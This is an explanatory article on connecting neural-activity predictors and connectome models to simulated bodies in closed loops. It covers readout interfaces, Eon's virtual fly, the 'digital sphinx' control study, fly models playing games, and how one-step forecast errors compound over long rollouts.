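# Running a brain-activity predictor in a closed loop: when a model of neural recordings is made to act

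## What is a neural-activity predictor, and what does it mean to close the loop?

A neural-activity predictor is a statistical model that estimates the probable next activity of a set of neurons from their past activity, with or without the sensory input the animal received at the time. Researchers train it on recordings from living brains. They use such models to test theories of neural circuits, to try out experiments on a computer before trying them on an animal, and to compensate for delays in brain-computer interfaces. These uses need only the forecast. But neural activity moves muscles, so a forecast of neural activity is indirectly a forecast of movement. An engineer could send the forecast to a simulated or robotic body, let the body move, and feed what the body then senses back to the model. The model's output would then help determine its own next input, which engineers call a closed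 loop.

*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the forecasting task, using 105 recording sessions from mice doing a visual task. Neuropixels probes, which are thin needles lined with electrodes, recorded spikes from about 89,800 neurons in all. A spike is the electrical pulse, about a millisecond long, that one neuron uses to signal to others. Each neuron's spikes are counted in 50-millisecond bins, and the count in each bin is small and very often zero. The model receives the counts from the last ten bins (half a second) for all the neurons in a session, up to 1,998 of them, and predicts the expected count for each neuron in the next bin. It receives no information about what was on the mouse's screen or how the mouse moved.

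Training adjusts the model to make a penalty as small as possible. If the model predicts an average of λ spikes from a neuron and the neuron fires x, the Poisson penalty that Minnick and colleagues use is λ − x log λ, plus a term that the model cannot affect. For a neuron that fired twice, the penalty is lowest at λ = 2 and rises steeply as λ approaches zero. The same half-second of history can be followed by different spike counts, and over many such cases the best λ is the average of those counts. Squared error, another common penalty, is also lowest at the average. A trained predictor therefore gives the average activity that followed similar histories in the recorded animals. The penalty has no term for food, safety or success at the task. A predicted average can be a fraction such as 0.3, but a neuron cannot fire 0.3 spikes, so anyone running the model on its own output must either feed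 the fraction back in or draw a whole number at random.

Many predictors learn from calcium imaging instead of spikes. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, a fluorescent protein in the cell brightens in response, and a microscope records the glow. The method covers far more of a small brain than electrodes can. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that the best recordings cover roughly 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain, but typically at only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. The glow also fades slowly. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, forecast calcium signals in zebrafish, mice and worms up to about 15 seconds ahead, and found that repeating the last observed value is hard to beat over short spans. A good short-range score on calcium data may be due in large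 part to the slow fading.

### The notation and the two loops

Five letters suffice for the whole system. Neural activity is x, sensory input is u, and an action, meaning a command to the muscles or motors, is a. The state of the body and the world around it is s. The letter d stands for a drive, a lasting internal state such as hunger or fear that changes which outcomes an animal works for. A complete system repeats four steps:

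1. **Predict:** draw xₜ₊₁ from P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, uₜ, uₜ₋₁, …)
2. **Read out:** aₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ₊₁)
3. **Move:** sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ₊₁)
4. **Sense:** uₜ₊₁ = h(sₜ₊₁)

P is the predictor, g is the readout that turns neural activity into movement commands, F is the physics of the body and world, and h is the sense organs. The inner loop lies entirely within step 1, where the model takes the activity it has just produced as the latest item of its neural history. The outer loop runs through all four steps, from predicted activity to action, to a changed body and world, and to new sensory input for step 1. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) also describes two feedback loops, but one joins the nervous system to the body and the other joins the body to its surroundings. Both belong to the outer loop here, because the model receives the feel of a bent limb as sensory input, just as it does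 the sight of a wall.

Step 1 deliberately omits the drive d. An animal's next neural activity depends on hunger as well as on recent activity and sensation, but the predictor receives no value for hunger, and the recordings don't directly contain one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that modulate neurons in these brains, and whole-brain recordings last minutes to hours. The predictor therefore has to extract any information about a drive from traces in a short stretch of x and u. For mouse spikes, that stretch is half a second, while hunger builds over hours. A hungry brain may well look different from a fed one in any half-second, but training doesn't guarantee that the predictor will learn the difference.

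### Four ways to run a predictor

The same trained model can behave quite differently depending on where its history and its sensory input come from.

| Way of running | Neural history | Sensory input | Loops closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | the recording | the recording, or none | neither |
| Stimulus-response | not used | a sequence fixed in advance | neither |
| Free-running | the model's own output | none, or a sequence fixed in advance | inner |
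| Full closed loop | the model's own output | the senses of the body it moves | inner and outer |

The easiest test is to predict one step ahead. After each forecast, the true activity replaces the prediction, so the next step starts from a correct history. Training a model this way is called teacher forcing. In a free run, or rollout, the model's outputs become its later inputs, so its errors can affect later predictions. The term "autoregressive" can mislead here, because Minnick and colleagues use it for a task whose only input is past spikes, while elsewhere it describes a model that uses its own predictions as input.

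The most complete recording-trained model so far was tested in a setup between a free run without any senses and a full closed loop. In *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025) converted calcium signals from larval zebrafish into spike probabilities and trained a network, with teacher forcing, to forecast them from about four seconds of neural activity and stimulus. They then tested it on a fish left out of training, feeding the network's predictions back in as its neural history. They report that errors grew more slowly than the number of steps. But at every step the stimulus was the one shown to the real fish, even if the predicted activity had strayed from the recording. The outer loop therefore stayed open, and part of the input stayed correct throughout.

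An experiment with a simulated fish shows how much that borrowed input can matter. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used simZFish, a simulation of a larval zebrafish with a body, water, eyes and a known neural circuit that makes it swim along with drifting stripes. They had the circuit's exact equations, so they could use the circuit to predict its own activity. It forecast almost perfectly when given both past activity and sensory input. With the sensory input set to zero, it did worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay at its recent average. The equations were still correct, but the circuit settles to rest without input, and in the recorded runs the stripes had kept it active.

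A model that learns from neural history alone can score well by attributing the effects of steady outside input to the brain's own dynamics. This error matters little while the world behaves as it did in the recordings. Once the model's output moves a body, the world no longer behaves that way, and a model without sensory input cannot detect the change.

In that study, even the predictors with sensory input were also given a signal for whether the fish was in the middle of a swimming bout. Lueckmann and colleagues had a good reason to supply it, because bouts start partly at random and every forecast would otherwise have been less precise. In a full closed loop, this signal would not be supplied from outside, because the system itself would have to start and stop the bouts.

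The outer loop thus lets a prediction error affect the next stimulus. In a recording, the animal's actions and their results are already fixed, so wrongly predicting a left turn doesn't change what the animal sees next. In a closed loop, the same error turns the body left, and the eyes take in whatever is there. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (Park, de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of dynamical systems, where coupling one system to another creates a larger system and some behaviour appears only in the coupled whole. Even good measurements of the predictor by itself are therefore incomplete evidence about the coupled system.

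### The hope of inherited motives

Some of the interest in models of brains comes from worry about artificial intelligence. People have motives that other people can broadly understand and live with, and some researchers have hoped that a machine built from human brain data would share those motives. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he came to the field mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI. He thought that imparting thought and behaviour from human brains directly to AI models might bring them closer to human values. He is now "less certain about this assumption", citing the speed of AI development, and recommends brain emulation for other purposes, chiefly as a scientific instrument. Others still hold the hope. Shiu writes in *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations* that embodied emulations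 "may be a path towards aligned AI".

Schons's doubt is mostly about timing. Another doubt, which applies to predictors in particular and holds even with unlimited time, is that a model can predict a motivated brain without being motivated itself. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer.

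A defender of the hope can answer that neural recordings are much richer than a diary. A drive is a state of the brain and its chemistry that shapes neural activity, so a model that forecasts the activity well enough should have to represent the drive. This argument has some merit. If hunger changes what the neurons do next, a predictor that tracks hunger will make smaller errors than one that does not, so training would favour tracking it, provided that the recordings include both hungry and fed animals.

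But good forecasts can also come from the wrong mechanism. In the simulated zebrafish, Lueckmann and colleagues used an automated search to write thousands of lines of candidate model code, and the best unconstrained model beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on familiar stimuli. When they examined how its units influenced one another, they found that it had largely missed the connections from an early visual area to a later one and relied on connections within the later area that do not exist in the circuit. Its accuracy fell sharply on a stimulus that was not in its training data. When the search also received a map of which connections exist, without their strengths, it recovered both the signs and the relative strengths of the links between the two areas. The circuit had only 36 units and no drives, so applying this result to hunger is an inference. But hunger is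 hidden, slow and mostly unrecorded, so it seems unlikely to be easier to recover than a visible connection.

Suppose a predictor does contain an accurate estimate of hunger. It uses the estimate to forecast what a hungry animal's neurons would do, and nothing in its training made it better off when food arrived. The estimate affects where a body goes only when the outer loop is closed, and the system may then begin to look as if it wants food. It is an open question whether anything in the system then has the same role that hunger has in an animal, and we can't answer it by measuring how accurate the forecasts are.

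### What exists so far

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published system in which a predictor trained on brain-wide recordings runs a body in a full closed loop. It is hard to be certain that none exists, but the reviews are consistent with this. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that consistent integration with embodied, interactive environments was "not yet standard practice". Park and colleagues, who propose to train models of roughly this kind, find that no existing approach yet provides the whole framework. The zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues has three of the necessary parts: sensory input, a working inner loop, and a second network that estimates the fish's behaviour from its brain state. However, that estimate doesn't drive a body or feed back into the sensory input.

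Three neighbouring kinds of system do have bodies.

- Connectome models begin from a map of neurons and synapses: *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) joins the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to muscles, a body and feedback from posture, and Human Progress' *The First Multi Behavior Brain Upload* describes a similar link between a fly connectome and a simulated fly.
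- Virtual animals learn to imitate recorded movement, like the virtual rat in *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), whose network activity researchers afterwards compared with recordings from rat motor cortex and striatum, or the 39-muscle primate hand in *Imitation learning of dexterous hand control uncovers muscle-level representations*.
- Other agents learn from a reward: Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, trained a simulated fish on a built-in incentive to explore and then compared its internal activity with whole-brain recordings.

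The virtual animals and the reward-trained agents first learn to move and are later compared with neural recordings. A predictor put in charge of a body would learn from the recordings first. BAAIWorm, another *C. elegans* model, falls partly between the two. Its builders checked its activity against whole-brain calcium imaging and ran it in a closed loop with a body, but the model is based on the worm's wiring.

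The simulated zebrafish study by Lueckmann and colleagues may have come closest to closing the loop without doing so. They had a simulated body and world, and accurate predictors of the circuit that drives the fish. The 36 predicted units included the command neurons that set its swimming and turning. Replacing the circuit with a predictor would seem to take modest engineering, but they scored the predictors on their forecasts and left the original circuit in control of the fish.

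## How does predicted activity move a body, and which part does the work?

Lueckmann and colleagues knew which units in their simulated zebrafish commanded swimming and turning, and what each command did to the body. A predictor trained on a real brain doesn't provide that information. It outputs a list of expected firing rates, sometimes nearly two thousand. Engineers have to design an interface between the predictor and the body by choosing which rates to read, what movement each should cause, how often the two exchange signals, and how the body's simulated senses enter the predictor. A capable interface may produce lifelike movement with almost any network, so lifelike movement alone is weak evidence about the brain model.

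### Eon's embodied fly

A simulated fruit fly is a well-documented example of such an interface. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video in which the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company assembled it, mostly from parts that other groups had published. The brain model is based on wiring that researchers traced in electron-microscope images, not on recordings, and has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Nobody trained it to forecast neural activity, so it is not a neural-activity predictor, but anyone attaching a predictor to a body would have to go through the same steps.

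The model's neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, leaks back towards rest, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same threshold and time constant. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the model's builders found by trial and error. The strength is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The wiring map does not contain the true strength or delay of any synapse.

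A fly's brain controls its body largely through descending neurons, whose fibres run from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. There are more than 1,000 of them, and Eon reads only a few. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. For feeding, Eon reads MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. Earlier research had linked these cells to these behaviours, and the connectome made it possible to find them in the model. Probes in a mouse brain, by contrast, mostly record cells whose identity is unknown, so the builder of a readout has to use simultaneous recordings of activity and movement to work out which cells go with turning.

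Eon's readout converts firing rates into a few high-level commands, such as how fast to walk and how sharply to turn. A readout could in principle set the force at each of the 87 joints in the simulated body, NeuroMechFly, but Eon's does not. Separate walking controllers, which their developers trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison seems fair, but it also means that the controllers supply the skill of walking on six legs. If the brain model sent only a constant forward signal, the legs would probably step just as smoothly.

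The link between the neurons and the controllers needs numbers that nobody has measured. A simple steering rule would be ω = k(r_L − r_R), where r_L and r_R are the firing rates of the left and right copies of a steering neuron, ω is the speed of turning to the left, and k is the gain, or how much turning a given difference in rates produces. Eon's team chose its mappings by hand and acknowledges in its post that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary. Wang-Chen and Ramdya find a similar gap closer to the muscles, where modellers often leave actuator gains as free parameters because they are hard to measure experimentally.

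The size of k determines whether the fly curves gently or spins on the spot. The sign matters even more, because with k negative, the brain activity that had turned the fly towards sugar would turn it away, and an observer would conclude that the fly avoids sugar. An apparent preference in the brain model can therefore come partly from k, which is part of the interface.

Eon's brain model and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The model computes its response to the latest sensory input, and the body follows the resulting commands until the next exchange. The company warns that this may be too slow for some behaviours. A fly turning at 7 radians a second rotates by about 6 degrees between exchanges. That would grow to 20 degrees with the mouse-spike predictor's 50-millisecond bins, and to more than a full circle with a calcium recording made at one image a second. A slow predictor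 could still choose between walking and stopping, but it would need a faster controller to place the legs.

The senses need an interface too. When the simulated legs or proboscis touch food, Eon's software activates the taste neurons for sugar in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons of the antennae. How strongly each stimulus should excite them is again a matter of judgement. For vision, a separate network, based on the wiring of 64 visual cell types, computes what the fly's visual neurons would do, and the software copies the result into the matching neurons of the brain model. The copied activity has little effect on what the fly does, and the company itself calls it somewhat "decorative". Invisible taste cues guide the fly to the banana, although someone who watches the visual neurons flicker as it approaches could easily conclude that it sees the banana.

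For a predictor trained on recordings, getting sensory signals in may be harder than getting movement out. The zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues takes the experimenters' stimulus as an input, so a simulated eye would have to deliver its signals in the same format. The mouse-spike model has no sensory input. An engineer could overwrite the activity of some visual neurons in the history it predicts from, but in the training recordings those neurons changed together with the rest of the brain. Overwriting only some of them therefore produces histories unlike any in the training data.

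Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross describing "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", a stronger claim than the technical post supports. The wiring carries sugar signals to feeding neurons and antennal touch signals to grooming neurons, as it did in a 2024 version of the brain model that had no body. But the gait comes from the walking controllers, and the engineers set the strengths of the links. The model also largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. The post warns against reading the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole repertoire.

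Outsiders can't easily check how much each part contributes. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post about an attempt to rebuild the system, reports finding code for the brain model but none for the embodied demonstration. Accounts of the method also differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says Eon joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Eon's own post, which seems the better guide here, describes imitation-trained controllers and hand-set links. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name for the fly than a full copy.

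### Why a high score can hide a useless readout

A readout uses only part of the brain's activity, so a predictor can have high average accuracy and still get the part that moves the body wrong. Suppose a model predicts the activity of 1,000 neurons with equal variance. It explains 90 percent of the variance in 990 of them and none in the 10 that control steering. Its overall score is 0.99 × 90 percent, or about 89 percent. A model equally good at all 1,000 would score 90 percent, so failing completely on the steering neurons lowers the score by less than one point.

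How the body then moves depends on how the engineer runs the model. If the readout receives predicted averages, the steering neurons stay at their usual rates, and the body never turns in response to anything. If the engineer draws spikes at random from the forecast, the body turns at random, even if the model forecasts everything else well.

Steering cells can make up an even smaller share of a model than in this example. A fly's descending neurons make up less than 1 percent of its brain model, and the steering cells are a tiny fraction of those. If training gives every neuron equal weight, predicting the steering cells correctly barely lowers the penalty. Traces of a turn may be spread widely through the brain, so a readout fitted to all 1,000 neurons in the example could recover the command from the other 990. This is a good reason not to read a handful of cells alone. But many of the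 other neurons may be active because the animal has already begun to turn, and a readout that relies on them would give the command late.

Two forecasts can also have the same score for every neuron but produce different turns. Suppose that, in the steering rule above, the forecasts for the left and right neurons are each off by 3 spikes a second. If both are too high, the errors cancel in r_L − r_R and the turn is correct. If one is too high and the other too low, the difference is off by 6 spikes a second. In general, a readout that sums neural activity with weights w has an error variance of wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecasting errors. The usual average score depends only on the diagonal of Σ, which holds each neuron's own error, so it does not reflect the weights or whether the errors of different neurons cancel or add up.

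Real motor systems seem to use such cancellation. In a 2014 study, Matthew Kaufman, Mark Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that knew which reach to make but had to wait for a signal to start. The neurons were active during the wait, but the arm stayed still. The data supported the explanation that changes in different neurons' activity largely cancelled out in their combined effect on the muscles. Neuroscientists call patterns of activity that cancel in this way output-null, and patterns that affect the muscles output-potent.

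A predictor could therefore get much of its score from output-null activity and still predict the output-potent part badly. Scoring only the output-potent part would also be a mistake, because output-null activity during the wait prepares the movement that follows, and a predictor that gets it wrong may then produce the wrong reach. A more useful test is to pass the recorded and predicted activity through the same fixed readout and compare the resulting movements.

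### The digital sphinx

With enough training, an interface can also produce good movement from a brain model that is plainly wrong. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might make the simulated fly walk if it were attached the way Eon's was. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built something close to this by giving a fly's body a worm's nervous system.

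The worm is *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. An earlier version of the paper by Brunton and colleagues divides them into 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons. The simulated fly body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing. The worm's sensory neurons receive fixed random mixtures of these signals, regardless of whether they respond to touch or to smell in a real worm. The signals then pass through the worm's wiring, which training does not change. An artificial network called the motor decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into twisting forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained only this decoder, using reinforcement learning, to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies.

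The result walks realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless, since worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone need more motor neurons than the worm has. They attribute the walking to the worm network acting as a reservoir, a fixed network that turns its input into a rich mixture of signals from which a trained decoder can extract the right output. The stepping legs drive the worm's neurons in a steady rhythm, so the motor neurons carry a scrambled record of the legs' recent movements, and the decoder learns which forces should come next. They add that a randomly connected network would do equally well, but they did not test this.

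eLife published the paper in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint, alongside its reviews and before the authors had revised it. The editors rated the work "valuable", the fourth-highest of five levels of significance, and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", the fourth-highest of six levels of strength. They also asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

The reviewers agreed that the warning was worth giving, but they doubted parts of the argument. One asked for missing controls that would replace the worm with a random network, a shuffled connectome, or a simpler dynamical system. The same reviewer said that copying a stretch of recorded movement may be an easy task, and that the warning should extend to any trained model with many parameters. Two reviewers noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's wiring might supply a real rhythm that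 the decoder adapts to legs. If so, the model is less meaningless than its makers claim. One of these two suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

These objections limit how far the result generalizes, but the central example still holds. The sphinx walked realistically with a brain model that was certainly wrong, so realistic walking does not show that a brain model is right. The sphinx also doesn't show how Eon's fly works, since Eon describes a hand-set link to walking controllers rather than one large trained decoder. In both cases, though, the quality of the gait comes mostly from a part trained on the movements of real flies.

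### Flies that play Doom

In September 2026 Google drew public attention to a new connectome of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, which Mineault considers potentially important because a simulated brain could then send signals to a simulated body through the fly's own motor pathways. Within days, programmers had connected the model to video games.

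The best known of these demonstrations plays Doom, a 1993 shooting game. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), software engineer Alex Wormuth's program turns the brightness of each frame into input for 3,335 of the fly's light-sensing cells, and the colour into input for another 811. Activity spreads through the network, and the program translates it into turning, advancing or shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this stimulation changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre.

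The design is a complete loop with a form of learning borrowed from the fly, but its results are poor. Infobae reports that the character still failed to survive after thousands of rounds. Playground.ru reports that Wormuth warns there is no evidence of learning and that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. In a New York Times report carried by Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), he says the fly has killed an enemy, but he doesn't think it has learned that this is how to beat the game. The interface also supplies meanings that the brain model lacks. No neuron in a fly stands for firing a gun, so the programmer had to decide which activity would count as a shot.

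Mineault looked for the demonstrations' source code and concluded that most of those he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time with music. Its creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. It makes little use of its visual input. Such a system can look responsive while mostly replaying a learned sequence, so its outer loop is nearly open even though every connection is in place. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome's own connections until the task succeeds. Mineault writes that in those projects "the connectome is beside the point". He considers a working sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

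### Controls that separate the brain model from the interface

The simplest control is to silence the brain model and see whether the behaviour survives. An experiment outside fly research shows what this can and can't establish. In one project, living human neurons in a dish, on hardware from the company Cortical Labs, play Doom through a software decoder. Sean Cole, who wrote the decoder, noted that it tended to learn to play by itself. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested the software without any living cells. In the main set of 451 runs, the player passed a modest score threshold in 27 percent of episodes with the software's usual neural signal, 7 percent with random noise in its place, and 8 percent with no signal. The results varied greatly with the random starting conditions. They suggest that the decoder needed a structured signal, but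 as Buntz says, they can't show that living neurons do the learning.

Silencing a network also can't show whether its particular wiring matters, as the digital sphinx illustrates. The sphinx's legs receive their commands through the worm's motor neurons, so silencing the worm network after training would very likely stop the walking. But the decoder depends on that network because it was trained with it. To test whether the worm's wiring matters, researchers would have to replace the worm network with a different one, train a new decoder for it, and compare the two.

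Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They placed the fly connectome between a trained sensory encoder and a trained muscle decoder, then trained the whole system, first to imitate an existing walking controller and then with reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to three alternatives: the connectome with its connections shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, a fully random network, and an ordinary artificial neural network. For each, they measured how far the fly's heading strayed from its target.

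| Network between encoder and decoder | Error in slow, straight walking | Error in fast turning |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Fully random network | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The fly's wiring gave the smallest error, so it made a difference. But the shuffled and ordinary networks also kept their heading fairly well, and even the random one could produce straight walking. A video of the connectome version alone would not show how little of its performance depended on the wiring. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the connectome had signed connection strengths while the shuffled and random networks had connections of equal strength. Jin and colleagues report that a version of the connectome without those strengths still outperformed the alternatives.

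The experiment treated glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although it often inhibits in the fly brain. Many connections therefore probably had the wrong sign, yet the simulated fly still walked, which suggests that training can make up for many such errors. The experiment is good evidence that fly wiring helps a model learn to control a fly's body, but much weaker evidence that the simulated neurons do the same jobs as their counterparts in a living fly.

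Retraining the interface for each network has its own drawback, because a powerful enough decoder can make very different brain models look alike. Researchers could avoid this by fixing every link between brain model and body in advance, using measurements from real animals, and then swapping the intact brain model for a shuffled one without adjusting anything else. Any change in behaviour would then come from the brain model. Eon's hand-set interface is nearly suited to this test. If the connectome were shuffled and the mappings left unchanged, contact with sugar should no longer lead to feeding. However, if the team tuned the mappings while watching the fly, they fitted the interface to the intact connectome, and a shuffled one would fail partly for that reason.

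Tests on new tasks avoid this problem. They also help answer one of the sphinx's reviewers, who asked whether anyone could have discovered from the trained model that it was meaningless if the builders had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. A decoder that has learned only to walk cannot produce the right grooming movements when dust lands on the antennae. If a brain model responds correctly in situations that its frozen interface was never trained or tuned for, the ability is much less likely to come from the interface. Researchers could also silence one type of neuron in the model and check whether the simulated fly loses the same behaviour as a living fly does, a test that a worm's wiring in a fly's body would have little chance of passing.

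A predictor trained on recordings has one advantage over a connectome model, because researchers can test its readout before they attach the predictor. They would fit the readout to recorded activity and the accompanying movements. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe how to estimate the forces involved by replaying an animal's filmed movements in a simulated body. The researchers would then freeze the readout and test it on new recordings. If real neural activity doesn't produce roughly the right movements, predicted activity can't be expected to do better.

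Once the readout passes, the predictor can replace the recording and be compared with several substitutes. One is a forecast that repeats the last observed activity, and another is the predictor's own output with the neurons' labels shuffled. The most demanding is a recording from the same animal at a different time, which has realistic activity in every neuron but no connection to what the body is now sensing. If the body finds food or avoids walls as well with that recording as with the predictor, its success comes from the readout and the walking controllers, not from the predictor's forecasts.

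## Why can a model that predicts well one step ahead go wrong over many?

No matter how good the readout is, the body depends on the predictor to keep producing the right kind of activity. One-step tests make this easy because they correct the model's history after every forecast. When the inner loop closes, those corrections stop. The mouse-spike predictor of Minnick and colleagues uses the previous ten bins as input, so after ten steps, or half a second, its input is entirely its own output.

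### How a small error grows

Let e(t) be the difference between the model's activity and the brain's after t steps. Two things contribute to the difference at the next step. The model would make a small error even with a correct history, and ε stands for the largest such error. The history is also wrong by e(t), which shifts the forecast further. If a difference in the history changes the forecast by at most L times as much, then

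e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + ε

In the worst case the two sides are equal, e(t+1) = L e(t) + ε. A run that starts with no error then has, after n steps,

e(n) = ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L is 1, old errors persist and the total is nε. When L is above 1, every old error grows at each step, and the total grows exponentially.

Suppose ε is 0.01, where 1 is the size of the brain's normal fluctuations, and the model runs for 100 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or 5 seconds.

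| L | Error after 100 steps if every error has the same direction | Typical error if the errors are random and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | about 26 | about 4 |

The one-step error is the same in every row. Errors share a direction when, for example, a model always underestimates the same neuron's activity, while random errors partly cancel. Either way, the error after many steps depends heavily on L, and a one-step test is little help in estimating L because the model always starts from the correct history.

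Neurons have maximum firing rates, so a real brain model couldn't sustain an error of 26. The recursion describes only the early growth. Later the error levels off at about the difference in activity between two unrelated moments of the recording. With L at 1.05, the worst-case error reaches 1 after 37 steps, less than two seconds. Cutting the one-step error tenfold, to an ε of 0.001, would delay this to 81 steps, only about doubling the useful length of the run.

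A real network stretches some differences in activity and shrinks others, so it doesn't have a single L. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of stretching in the fastest-growing direction. A system whose activity stays within bounds is chaotic if this exponent is positive. An L of 1.05 per 50-millisecond step corresponds to an exponent of about 1 per second.

### What happens with recorded brains

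Minnick and colleagues trained seven kinds of network to forecast mouse spikes one step ahead. They scored each neuron by the correlation between its predicted and actual spike counts, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation, and gave more weight to neurons whose activity varied more. The best network scored 0.500 on a set of 39 sessions, and 0.556 when trained and tested on all 105. Without the weighting, the average on the 39 sessions was only 0.167. Predictions of the neurons' summed activity scored 0.756, so the network predicted the recorded population's overall activity much better than it predicted which neurons were active.

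Minnick and colleagues then ran all seven networks on their own output in one representative session. In the five best one-step forecasters, the correlation for individual neurons fell close to zero within about 10 steps. The population correlation lasted longer in most networks, but in two it became unstable after about 5 steps and was negative at times. A spiking network, whose units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses, had the lowest one-step score, but its forecasts for individual neurons lasted longest, with a correlation of about 0.07 at 20 steps. Minnick and colleagues suggest that pulses amplify small errors less than continuous values do. A correlation of 0.07 in one session is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern expected if the spiking network has a larger one-step error ε and a smaller error-growth factor L.

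Compounding errors explain only part of the decline. Scores are also low because spikes are partly random. If a neuron fires 0.3 spikes per bin on average, its underlying rate varies by about 0.15 around that average, and its spikes follow the Poisson distribution, then even a model that predicted the exact rate at every moment would have a correlation of only about 0.26 with the spike counts. Minnick and colleagues estimate such ceilings from the recordings, and their best model reached 73.6 percent of the ceiling for the median neuron.

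Long forecasts can also go wrong because of events the model cannot detect. In a one-step test, a new image on the mouse's screen soon affects the recorded activity, which the model can use for its next forecast. In a rollout, the model runs on its own predictions, so it never receives the effect of the image. Its forecast would get worse with time even if its own errors did not grow. In the zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues, errors grew more slowly than the number of steps. That model received the real fish's stimulus throughout its run, which may have kept pulling its activity back towards the recording.

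To isolate the effect of compounding errors, researchers need to compare a recursive forecast with a direct one. A direct forecaster predicts the tenth step from the recorded history, without using its own predictions of the first nine. Like a recursive model, it has no information about what happens after the history ends. If the two are otherwise equally good, any extra error in the recursive forecast comes from the recursion. Minnick and colleagues did not make this comparison.

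Duan and colleagues' model, POCO, takes 48 time steps of calcium signals and predicts the next 16 all at once. They compared it with other models, including a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer predicted one step at a time and used each prediction as input for the next. They score a perfect forecast 1, a forecast no better than repeating the last observed value 0, and anything worse below 0. In the two zebrafish datasets, the models predicted 512 combined signals instead of the activity of single neurons.

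| Model | Type of forecast | Zebrafish, first dataset | Zebrafish, second dataset | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POCO | direct | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Transformer | recursive | −0.78 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| POCO's population encoder alone | direct | −0.97 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Piecewise-linear recurrent network | recursive | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

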